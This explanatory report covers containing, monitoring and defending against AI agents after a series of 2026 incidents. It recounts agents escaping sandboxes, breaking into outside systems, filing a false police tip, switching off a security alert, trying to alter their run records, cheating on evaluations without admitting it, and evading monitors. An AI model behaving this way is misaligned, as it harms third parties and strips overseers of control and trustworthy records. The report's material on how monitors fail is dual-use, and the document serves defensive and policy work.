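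Credentials that expire within minutes limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. They don't stop an agent from misusing its own credential before it expires, or from using someone else's that it finds. For example, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using passwords and keys that Hugging Face's users had accidentally left in public.

### Machines, networks and model weights

With single-use infrastructure, the operator starts each task in a fresh environment and deletes it afterwards, so planted text, hidden programs and notes from one task can't affect the next. The agent also loses anything useful it learned, so the operator has to decide what to carry over. OpenAI was already using a separate container for each run, but the agents left their notes in the shared service outside the containers. The October practices therefore recommend that organisations restrict agents to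 intended channels of communication and look for places where an agent could leave something behind.

A network allowlist names the destinations an agent may contact, and a monitored gateway blocks all others and records the traffic. These controls would have stopped Anthropic's models from reaching strangers' systems. An allowlist is weaker when a permitted destination can reach the internet. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents had taken full control of its virtual machine, but the outbound network controls still blocked its attempt to go online. It got out through the package service, which it was allowed to use. An operator therefore has to check what else each permitted service can reach. An agent that has to write to members of the public is harder to contain, because email gives it a way out that the operator can't close.

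If someone copies a model's weights to another machine, the copy runs without any of the original operator's controls. The October practices single out channels for copying weights, and for running a model where nobody is monitoring it. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI's experience suggests that keeping track of copies is a separate task. It reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use on 29 July. Limits on copying matter only to organisations that hold weights, which a business renting a model over the internet does not. The limits come too late for models that anyone can download.

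### Approval and reversal

The agencies want a person to approve any action that can't be undone before the agent takes it. They also say that the designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself can avoid asking.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a news report that an Australian gym customer's AI assistant had changed a booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step, and the assistant couldn't put the other customer back. An approval step would have helped if the screen had shown "remove this person from the list", but not if it had shown only "complete the booking".

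Approvers also get tired, and after hundreds of correct requests they will probably start to click through them. A person who sees only the agent's own summary is relying on the agent they are meant to check. OpenAI offers an intermediate option that takes less human effort, in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and then blocks them or asks the user. In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested. This is useful, but the reviewer would still have missed some dangerous actions, and because it is a model, it could also make mistakes.

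Approval matters less when the operator can undo what an agent does. If the operator keeps earlier versions of files and can restore them, the agent can work faster and a mistake wastes an hour. Backups do not help if the agent discloses private information, such as a medical record, because the operator cannot undo the disclosure.

### Testing the controls

The October practices tell organisations to test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. They allow AI testers only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, since an agent told to break out may succeed. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, without internet access and under close supervision. The model must stop and report if it gets out, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

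Testing finds flaws but can't prove that none remain. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents found unknown flaws in the package service. Updates can also reopen paths that were closed, so OpenAI now plans to test continuously. Anthropic reviewed its own sandboxes and found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

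It is less clear who should do the testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few little-known non-profits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike after the July break-in. The two kinds of tester have different skills, so an operator facing a serious risk would benefit from using both.

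### An example: a ministry's payment agent

Suppose a ministry runs an agent that handles grants for home insulation. It reads claims that arrive by email, looks up each claimant in a database and issues the payment. It handles 400 claims a day, averaging €500 each, so it pays out about €200,000 daily. The table compares what the agent could do when the ministry switched it on with what it can do under the ministry's controls.

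| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | The whole shared inbox | The one message that contains the claim |
| Send email | To anyone | A reply to the claimant's address on file |
| Delete email | Yes | No |
| Query the database | Every record | The record for that claim |
| Change bank details | Yes | No; a clerk phones the claimant |
| Issue payments | Any amount, to any account, at once | Up to €2,000, to the account on file, after a 24-hour hold; a clerk approves anything larger |
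| Log in | As a finance officer, with a permanent password | As itself, with a key that expires after one claim |
| Use the internet | Any site | Only the mail, database and payment systems, through a gateway |
| Keep notes between claims | Yes | No; each claim starts in a fresh environment |

Now someone submits a claim with an instruction hidden in the attachment. It tells the agent to send all of today's payments to a new account, email out the list of claimants and delete the message. Before the controls were in place, an agent that followed the instruction could do all three. The ministry might lose €200,000 and leak every claimant's personal details, and the logs would show a finance officer doing it.

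Even with the controls in the table, the agent may still follow the planted instruction, because none of them makes the model better at spotting planted text. But it can't see the other claims, change an account or delete the message. The most the attacker can gain is approval of his own false claim, worth up to €2,000, or 1% of the earlier loss. The money would go to an account the ministry already has on file, and staff would have a day to stop the payment.

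A patient attacker could submit fifty false claims and try for €100,000. That is ordinary benefit fraud, and the ministry needs its usual eligibility checks to guard against it, preferably in a program the agent can't influence. The same limits would help if there were no attacker and the agent started approving doubtful claims to clear a backlog.

The six agencies might still object, because they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying out public money hardly qualifies. Read strictly, their advice means that the agent should prepare each payment and a clerk should issue it. But they also allow agents to take high-impact actions once a person has approved them, which suggests that they expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

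### What a written instruction can do

The ministry could have left the agent's permissions unchanged and told it in writing never to pay more than €2,000. That would have taken a minute, and on most days it would probably have worked.

Written instructions can have a large effect. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions that its customers' agents use, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Even a very low rate can be too high for an operator with enough runs. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, and at 400 claims a day, the ministry would pass that number in two months. The ministry's agent is not taking hacking tests, so its rate could be quite different, but nobody would know it in advance.

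The wording of an agent's instructions also matters. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no connection. This instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

An agent can also read text that conflicts with its instructions. One of OpenAI's agents had stopped because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task, but it went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to, with a six-minute deadline. Other agents that found the same message board refused to take part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives".

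An operator should use software to enforce any limits that software can check, such as those on amounts, accounts and destinations. Written instructions should cover what software can't easily check, such as telling the agent to hand over cases that look odd and not to promise a claimant a decision. The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. If it can mark a claim as "unable to process" without that being treated as an error, it has less reason to improvise.

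### What the controls cost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company said its research had faced significant cost and delay. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

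A general effort to improve security may not address the weakest point. Starting in April, months before it discovered the break-ins, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners.

Stricter limits can also make a test less informative. An isolated agent may behave differently from one on the open internet, and some abilities are hard to measure offline. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute's testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic now considers such access case by case, depending on whether the testers can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope.

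For an ordinary operator, the main drawback of requiring approval is the staff time it takes. If a clerk at the ministry spent three minutes on each of the 400 daily claims, approval would take 20 hours a day, or nearly three full-time jobs. If only 40 claims a day were large or unusual enough to need a clerk, it would take two hours. Reviewing only those claims keeps most of the benefit of the agent and accepts a small, capped loss on the rest. The six agencies would put containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. They suggest first asking whether the task needs an agent, or needs doing at all.

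CISA, the NSA and Britain's NCSC all signed guidance against giving agents broad access to critical systems, but agents would probably need such access for the network defence their governments plan under the American strategy and Britain's Cyber Shield. Governments could begin with agents that find weaknesses and propose repairs, and let them make repairs only where staff can undo the change quickly. This would make defence slower than ministers want, and it may be too slow in some attacks.

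## How would anyone notice that an agent has gone beyond its task?

Containment can fail without anyone noticing. Developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the break-ins of summer 2026. But Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police hadn't noticed it because it had gone to spam and never reached a detective.

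Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These rules didn't forbid submitting forms, so an automated check against them could have let the false homicide tip through. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic has since ended that testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

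Google took longer, needing roughly four months to confirm that its model Gemini had broken into three companies in May, according to Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga executive who counted the summer's incidents for TechRadar. Google may have spent some of that time investigating a suspicion, so not all of the delay was necessarily a failure to notice.

### What each layer shows

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA name four layers to monitor. Each gives a partial view.

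| Layer | What staff can watch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Written reasoning and answers | Reasoning that the model doesn't write out; false accounts of its own conduct |
| Harness | Tool calls, including refused ones | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Host machine | Running programs, opened files, logins | Whether a permitted action serves the task; anything on other machines |
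| Network | Destinations, timing and volume of traffic | Encrypted contents; misuse of a permitted destination |

The model layer is the best place to look for the reason behind an action. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of trouble. Zack Korman, whose company Embroidery makes monitoring systems, told Inc. Russia that this reasoning is the most reliable indicator of a problem. In one incident, agents' notes included plans to manipulate evidence.

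The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the model layer less dependable when it put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five cheated, meaning they broke a rule or took a shortcut outside the bounds of the task. When asked, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some wrote barely any reasoning for the step where they cheated, and a model could consider whether an action counted as cheating and still take it. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimum figures because the AI monitor it used to find cases may have missed some.

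The harness records each tool call, but if an agent writes a program and runs it, the harness may record only the command that started the program. The host machine's logs can show that the program ran and which files it opened, but not whether opening those files served the task. For example, when the ministry's payment agent pays a fraudulent claim, the host's log looks the same as it would for a genuine one.

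Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed the 2026 incidents, prefers detailed network logs to AI monitors, because a model may try to deceive an AI monitor if it suspects one is watching. He told Inc. Russia that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had monitored its network carefully enough. The criticism fits Anthropic's hacking tests, since any connection from those machines to the internet should have raised an alarm. OpenAI's case was harder because its agents' traffic went to a package service they had permission to use, though the volume, which eventually overloaded the service, was a clue. In the Philadelphia case, a visit to a public website would not have stood out in a network log, because the test consisted of such visits.

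One layer of monitoring can make up for another. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible exercise, and the model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. But Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that standard security monitoring doesn't pick up odd patterns in a model's output. A made-up witness statement would be an example.

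A monitor also has to warn people in time for them to act. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises research from the University of Oxford and SaferAI on what developers have disclosed about monitoring their own coding agents. OpenAI said it covered about 99.9% of this traffic and reviewed it about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, an automated system did most of the monitoring, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week. At either company, an agent's code could already be part of the product when a warning appeared. Half an hour is soon enough to call the police and withdraw a tip, but it may be too late to stop a break-in. Anthropic has since introduced real-time monitoring for web-search tests that need an internet connection, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

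### Bounds, decoys and tests of the monitors

Practice 3 of the October document is titled "Monitor for Unexpected Activity", and staff can't recognise unexpected activity until they have decided what to expect. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies therefore ask operators to define each agent's security boundaries and scope of action. If Anthropic had written that its model could read web pages but send nothing, the Philadelphia tip would have been a clear breach, which a simple program could detect without judging whether a message to the police was harmful.

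The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent should never go. CISA had published general guidance on decoys a month earlier. Its main recommendation is the honeytoken, a fake file, password or record planted among real ones. Staff have no reason to touch a honeytoken, so an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys* describes a worked example involving a medium-sized water company. The company first looks for attacks its existing monitoring would miss, such as theft of its cloud backups, and then decides where decoys would help.

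A decoy for an agent has to sit outside the agent's bounds, which is another reason to write those bounds down. An employee won't open a fake payroll file, but an agent told to summarise a whole folder will, as part of its task. If a decoy is untouched, that is only weak evidence that the agent stayed within its bounds, because the agent may have gone somewhere else.

Decoys may catch agents more easily than people, at least for now. The security company Sysdig planted a file containing an instruction to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven intruder it tracked repeated the marker, while a human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and moved on. Sysdig's strategist added that a decoy has to suit the adversary and that distracting an intruder doesn't contain it.

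Under Practice 4, operators should test their monitors by having both people and AI systems attack them, and should keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs. They should also treat anything the monitored model writes as a possible attack on the monitor, according to the National Law Review. An AI monitor needs this last precaution because it is as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other model. The agencies' later practices add a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or is tampered with.

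An agent can disable a monitor without being hostile. At OpenAI, a user told an internal agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off a security alert, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*. Testers who tried only hostile instructions could easily have missed this. Running the alert where the agent had no permission to change it would have been safer.

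Monitors also go out of date. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that a new model behaves differently immediately, but the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them. Operators would therefore need to repeat the tests with each new model.

### Records the agent can't alter

Parnes objects that the agencies' four layers leave out identity. He means the systems that control who may log in to what, and the access tokens, or digital keys, that let a program use email, cloud storage and other services. A deployed agent does most of its work through these systems. Their logs are independent evidence of what the agent did, because the agent doesn't write them.

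The omission matters most to a business that rents its agent. The vendor holds the record of the agent's reasoning and steps, but the business has the logs of its own login system, databases and cloud services, and can use them to learn what each agent normally does. If an agent that usually reads invoices starts creating new access keys, those logs will show it even if the agent's own report leaves it out.

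Parnes would store these records where the agent can't reach them and treat the agent's reports about itself as claims to check. The October practices also call for tamper-resistant logs. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on monitoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that agents had succeeded in tampering with their recorded reasoning.

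Many organisations delete their logs too early. Parnes puts the typical retention period at 90 days. That period would have covered the Philadelphia tip and, with six days to spare, the Medicare case. A company whose systems Gemini entered in May could have deleted the relevant logs before Google confirmed the breach four months later.

Parnes helped found a security company, so he has a commercial interest in what organisations monitor, but the gap he describes is real. The agencies discuss limiting credentials beforehand and revoking them afterwards, and could have added monitoring them in between. But identity logs show an agent that uses a stolen password as the password's owner, and they can't record a visitor to a public form that requires no login.

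### How much weight monitoring can bear

Agents now produce more text than people can read. One evaluation in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) generated almost 13 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was one of three auditors of an incident in which about 12,000 agents coordinated their actions. He told Inc. Russia that it would have been physically impossible to work out what happened without AI.

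Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The institute had predicted this in May, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of it was happening faster than they had anticipated.

Monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning depends partly on the model needing to write out its working to solve hard problems. AISI tested this with mathematics questions. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网. If models can do more without written working, a monitor will have less reasoning to read.

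Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI saw this only when models were explicitly instructed to do it, and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another experiment, researchers told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, whose developer it has not named, reached 32%. The monitor caught almost every attempt when escaping took the most complicated steps.

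The 45% figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of all its runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one in six of all runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. That is still a poor result for a monitor used alone, and a good reason to give the monitor access to the model's reasoning as well.

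Models may also behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Test results are not always too flattering, however. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

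AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, but developers have some influence over it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect how readable a model's reasoning is. A government could reasonably ask them to measure, before each release, how often monitors still catch the model's bad behaviour.

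In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developer didn't intend. It based this partly on its monitoring of how the models are used inside the company. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, more than to safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

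The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. If METR is right about why the risk is low, the reassurance lasts only until there is a more capable model.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose agents in one country run a million sessions a day, and 10 of those sessions are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day while catching about 10 harmful sessions.

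On most days it catches all 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions, or about 1,000, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. After a week, many of those people will have stopped looking closely.

A monitor that caught every harmful session would find only one more every ten days, and it would raise just as many false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 100 false alarms a day, which three people could handle.

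A second check can achieve something similar. Apollo Research, which studies unauthorised behaviour by models, sells a monitor called Watcher in which a quick general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised one, which can block them or ask a person. If a second check in the invented example cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 99% of the real ones, staff would see about 20 alarms a day, half of them real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two copies of the same model probably wouldn't.

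It also helps to focus on settings where agents go beyond their tasks more often. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006 hacking tests. The hypothetical detector would have flagged those six runs and about 141 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 25 would have been real. Investigators would spend far less time on false alarms than if they searched all of the country's sessions.

### What a government could watch

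The same arithmetic is a reason for a government not to inspect every agent session itself. Most of its narrower options are better for tracing an agent than for noticing one.

The national register that Atir proposed could show who owned an agent once somebody had noticed it, but it wouldn't detect anything. Parnes wants each organisation to keep an inventory of its agents, listing their owners, their access and the models they run on. A government could require hospitals, banks and power companies to keep one, and ask to see it after an incident. A central copy would be out of date within days, and attackers would find it useful.

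An agent identifier would be a signed code that the operator's software attached to each request, so that the website receiving it could check who was responsible. With such a code on the Philadelphia form, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July if someone had checked the spam folder. Criminals would leave the code off, and an agent that got out by an unplanned route might not carry it, so identifiers would mainly help with mistakes by well-meaning operators. Once most legitimate agents carried a code, though, websites could be more suspicious of automated visitors without one.

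Shared threat data would help the organisations an agent might reach next. The victim of a break-in can see what happened on its own systems, and the developer can see what the agent was trying to do. A national cyber agency could combine the two and warn others which addresses, accounts or malicious packages to look for. These warnings may quickly become outdated, since an agent can take a different route next time. Carnegie's proposal for real-time monitoring would also need this kind of data sharing. NIST plans to examine what information organisations need to share about AI incidents and how logging should change, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

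Many agents run on machines rented from cloud providers, which know who pays, how many machines each customer starts and roughly where the traffic goes. Requiring providers to verify customers and keep those records would help investigators trace an agent to its operator. Requiring them to inspect what customers run would uncover more, but it would expose the private data of every business that rents a machine. Neither rule would apply to an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware.

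Cost limits what a government can ask of smaller organisations. A clinic with one part-time technician can't pay for an AI monitor that reads every session, let alone for people to check its alarms. It could set up a few decoy files, which CISA rates as low in complexity, and keep its login records longer.

The privacy objection applies even when operators keep the logs themselves. The resident who lets an agent renew her parking permit gives it her address, her card number and perhaps her inbox, and a complete log contains all of them. Participants at NIST's May workshop described a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The National Law Review advises companies to resolve this tension before an incident, and Microsoft notes that privacy defaults already limit what investigators can find.

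One compromise would be to keep basic facts, such as which agent used which system and when, for a year or more, and to delete the contents within weeks unless an alarm has gone off. Many people would accept this for a parking permit, but in a case as slow as Google's, investigators would learn that an agent had entered a system and could no longer find out why.

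## Are ordinary security measures enough against agents run by attackers?

An attacker who runs an agent has no reason to limit its access, so stopping it is mainly up to the organisations it attacks. National cyber agencies give those organisations much the same advice as before agents existed: patch software, require strong logins and put fewer systems on the internet. That advice fits the attacks investigators have described so far. It is less certain that most organisations can follow it quickly enough, or that it will work against the strongest models of late 2026.

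### What attackers have done with agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly thirty targets around the world. The group automated 80 to 90% of the operation. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes the operation as the first known large campaign that an AI system mostly planned and executed. Using a commercial model was risky for the group because the developer could notice and expose the activity.

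The next prominent case was in Taiwan. Between 1 and 4 July 2026, agents entered government systems through a single portal, mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. They then reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. These figures come from Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, which called the level of autonomy unprecedented in an attack on a government target.

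Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July, but its account is more modest than Dream's. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry described a mix of conventional hacking and agents, and did not say where the attacks came from. Dream's researchers suspect a link to China because the operators' messages were in simplified Chinese. The government began issuing alerts on 20 July, sixteen days after the campaign Dream described had ended.

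By the autumn, similar tools were available to almost anyone. ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defences, appeared in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. It plans an attack and supplies the tools, using whichever language model the user connects. The FBI found that in some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

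On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) named ARTEX and four similar frameworks. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The agency didn't say how many incidents there were or how much damage the attackers did.

Most targets seem to withstand attacks that use AI agents. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that one Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, or about one in 22. It also reports that another group tried to reach more than 2,250 customers of the backup provider ConnectWise, and that investigators identified at least 162 compromises, or about one in 14. The true rates may be higher, since some victims may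 not yet know they were compromised. A low success rate is also no great obstacle to an attacker if each attempt takes few resources.

### A test on a hardened network

The attackers using ARTEX mostly choose cheap models. AISI has tested better ones on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in, which it spent five months building. Britain's NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

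In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had none of the clutter that builds up in a real one.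 Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it may have been more secure than many live networks.

Haigh warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thinks the newest models could probably break into some British organisations unaided. How the models solved the exercise is also a reason for caution, because they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises. CISA's finding that attackers' agents use familiar techniques describes the tools of autumn 2026 and may not stay true once attackers have models like these.

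### The case for familiar measures

CISA argues that the frameworks let attackers try more organisations, and more routes into each, at greater speed, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. A control that blocks a technique should therefore work against both people and agents. For example, if an account requires a second proof of identity, a stolen password alone won't let an agent in, however many times the agent tries it.

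British evidence supports this. In its annual review, the NCSC found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote access service. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the review covers the year to 31 August 2026, so it does not include the surge in attacks with ARTEX in October.

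The NCSC reached much the same conclusion in its advice of 24 November, after that surge. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that, according to the NCSC, the frameworks mostly find default or leaked passwords, weak interfaces between programs and badly configured infrastructure. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's auditors, includes an example from February, in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign and got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

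Several security specialists made a broader version of this case to Johnson (2026) in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne wants businesses to harden their systems. He takes the summer's break-ins seriously but objects to using them to argue that AI will hack and then control everything. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, wants companies to restrict agents' permissions and watch for odd behaviour. He accepts that this will reduce capability and speed somewhat, as security controls usually do.

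Anthropic's chief executive warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how the swarm would persist or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, so they can't escape by copying themselves onto ordinary computers.

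These are good answers to predictions of catastrophe, but the organisations on CISA's list have a smaller and more immediate problem. Even if Martin is right about the internet, a criminal with a cheap model can still steal a hospital's patient records. Tait's point about hardware helps less here, because an attacker doesn't need Anthropic's largest model to find a default password.

TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, by a security practitioner, comes closest to reconciling the two sides. If a machine has no connection to another part of the network, an attacker's better prompt won't create one, so firm barriers still work. But almost no organisation has a single barrier that applies the same controls everywhere. Most have fifteen years of overlapping products, exceptions and half-finished upgrades, with gaps between them.

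### Cheap attention and slow decisions

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks agents change who gets an attacker's close attention. Skilled hackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Attackers can now use agents to study even an obscure organisation's forgotten websites and home-made applications, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*.

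An attacker's agent could be much more likely than a person to find a way in, simply because it can examine more systems. Suppose an organisation has 100 systems on the internet, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a weakness that an attacker can use. A person with time to examine five of them has about a 5% chance of finding a way in. An agent using the same techniques on all 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100).

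The real position is probably worse, because neglected systems tend to have more weaknesses. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against supplier portals, staff tools and old services. Taiwan's ministry described attackers using backup and test systems to reach other systems. After the FBI's notice, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, held an emergency session with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had already been hit. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reports that they listed forgotten and acquired systems among the entry points.

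States would benefit from agents too. Just Security cites research on Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, which became much cruder within weeks of the invasion as the attackers used up their prepared resources. With agents, such a campaign could last longer.

Roth is also concerned about response time. He says an alert can arrive within seconds, but the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. That hour matters a good deal in an intrusion that reaches privileged access in three hours. Google's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to test them, warns that agents often finish before an analyst has looked at the alert. Digital Magazin's *Googles Red Team zerlegt agentische Angriffsketten* points out that Google gave no figures for agent attacks it had observed.

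The security chiefs' experience suggests that organisation is a bigger obstacle than technology. The Cloud Security Alliance found that response teams built to handle one incident at a time were facing attacks on several sites at once, and that organisations couldn't bring in a new defence within a month under their purchasing rules. An organisation that decides in advance who may disconnect which systems will at least save the time needed to find that person.

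None of this contradicts CISA, since Roth also wants strong logins, faster patching and offline backups. The disagreement is over whether organisations can keep protecting their important systems first and the rest later. If agents examine every system, that approach fails even though each of the measures still works.

### Fewer systems, faster patches

Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means that organisations should keep only the features, supplier connections and long-lived passwords they can justify, and should withdraw some services altogether. In the example above, cutting the number of systems from 100 to 50 reduces the chance of a break-in from 63% to 39%. Halving the chance of a weakness in each of the 100 systems has the same effect, but someone then has to maintain all 100 at the higher standard, whereas systems that have been removed need no patches and raise no alarms.

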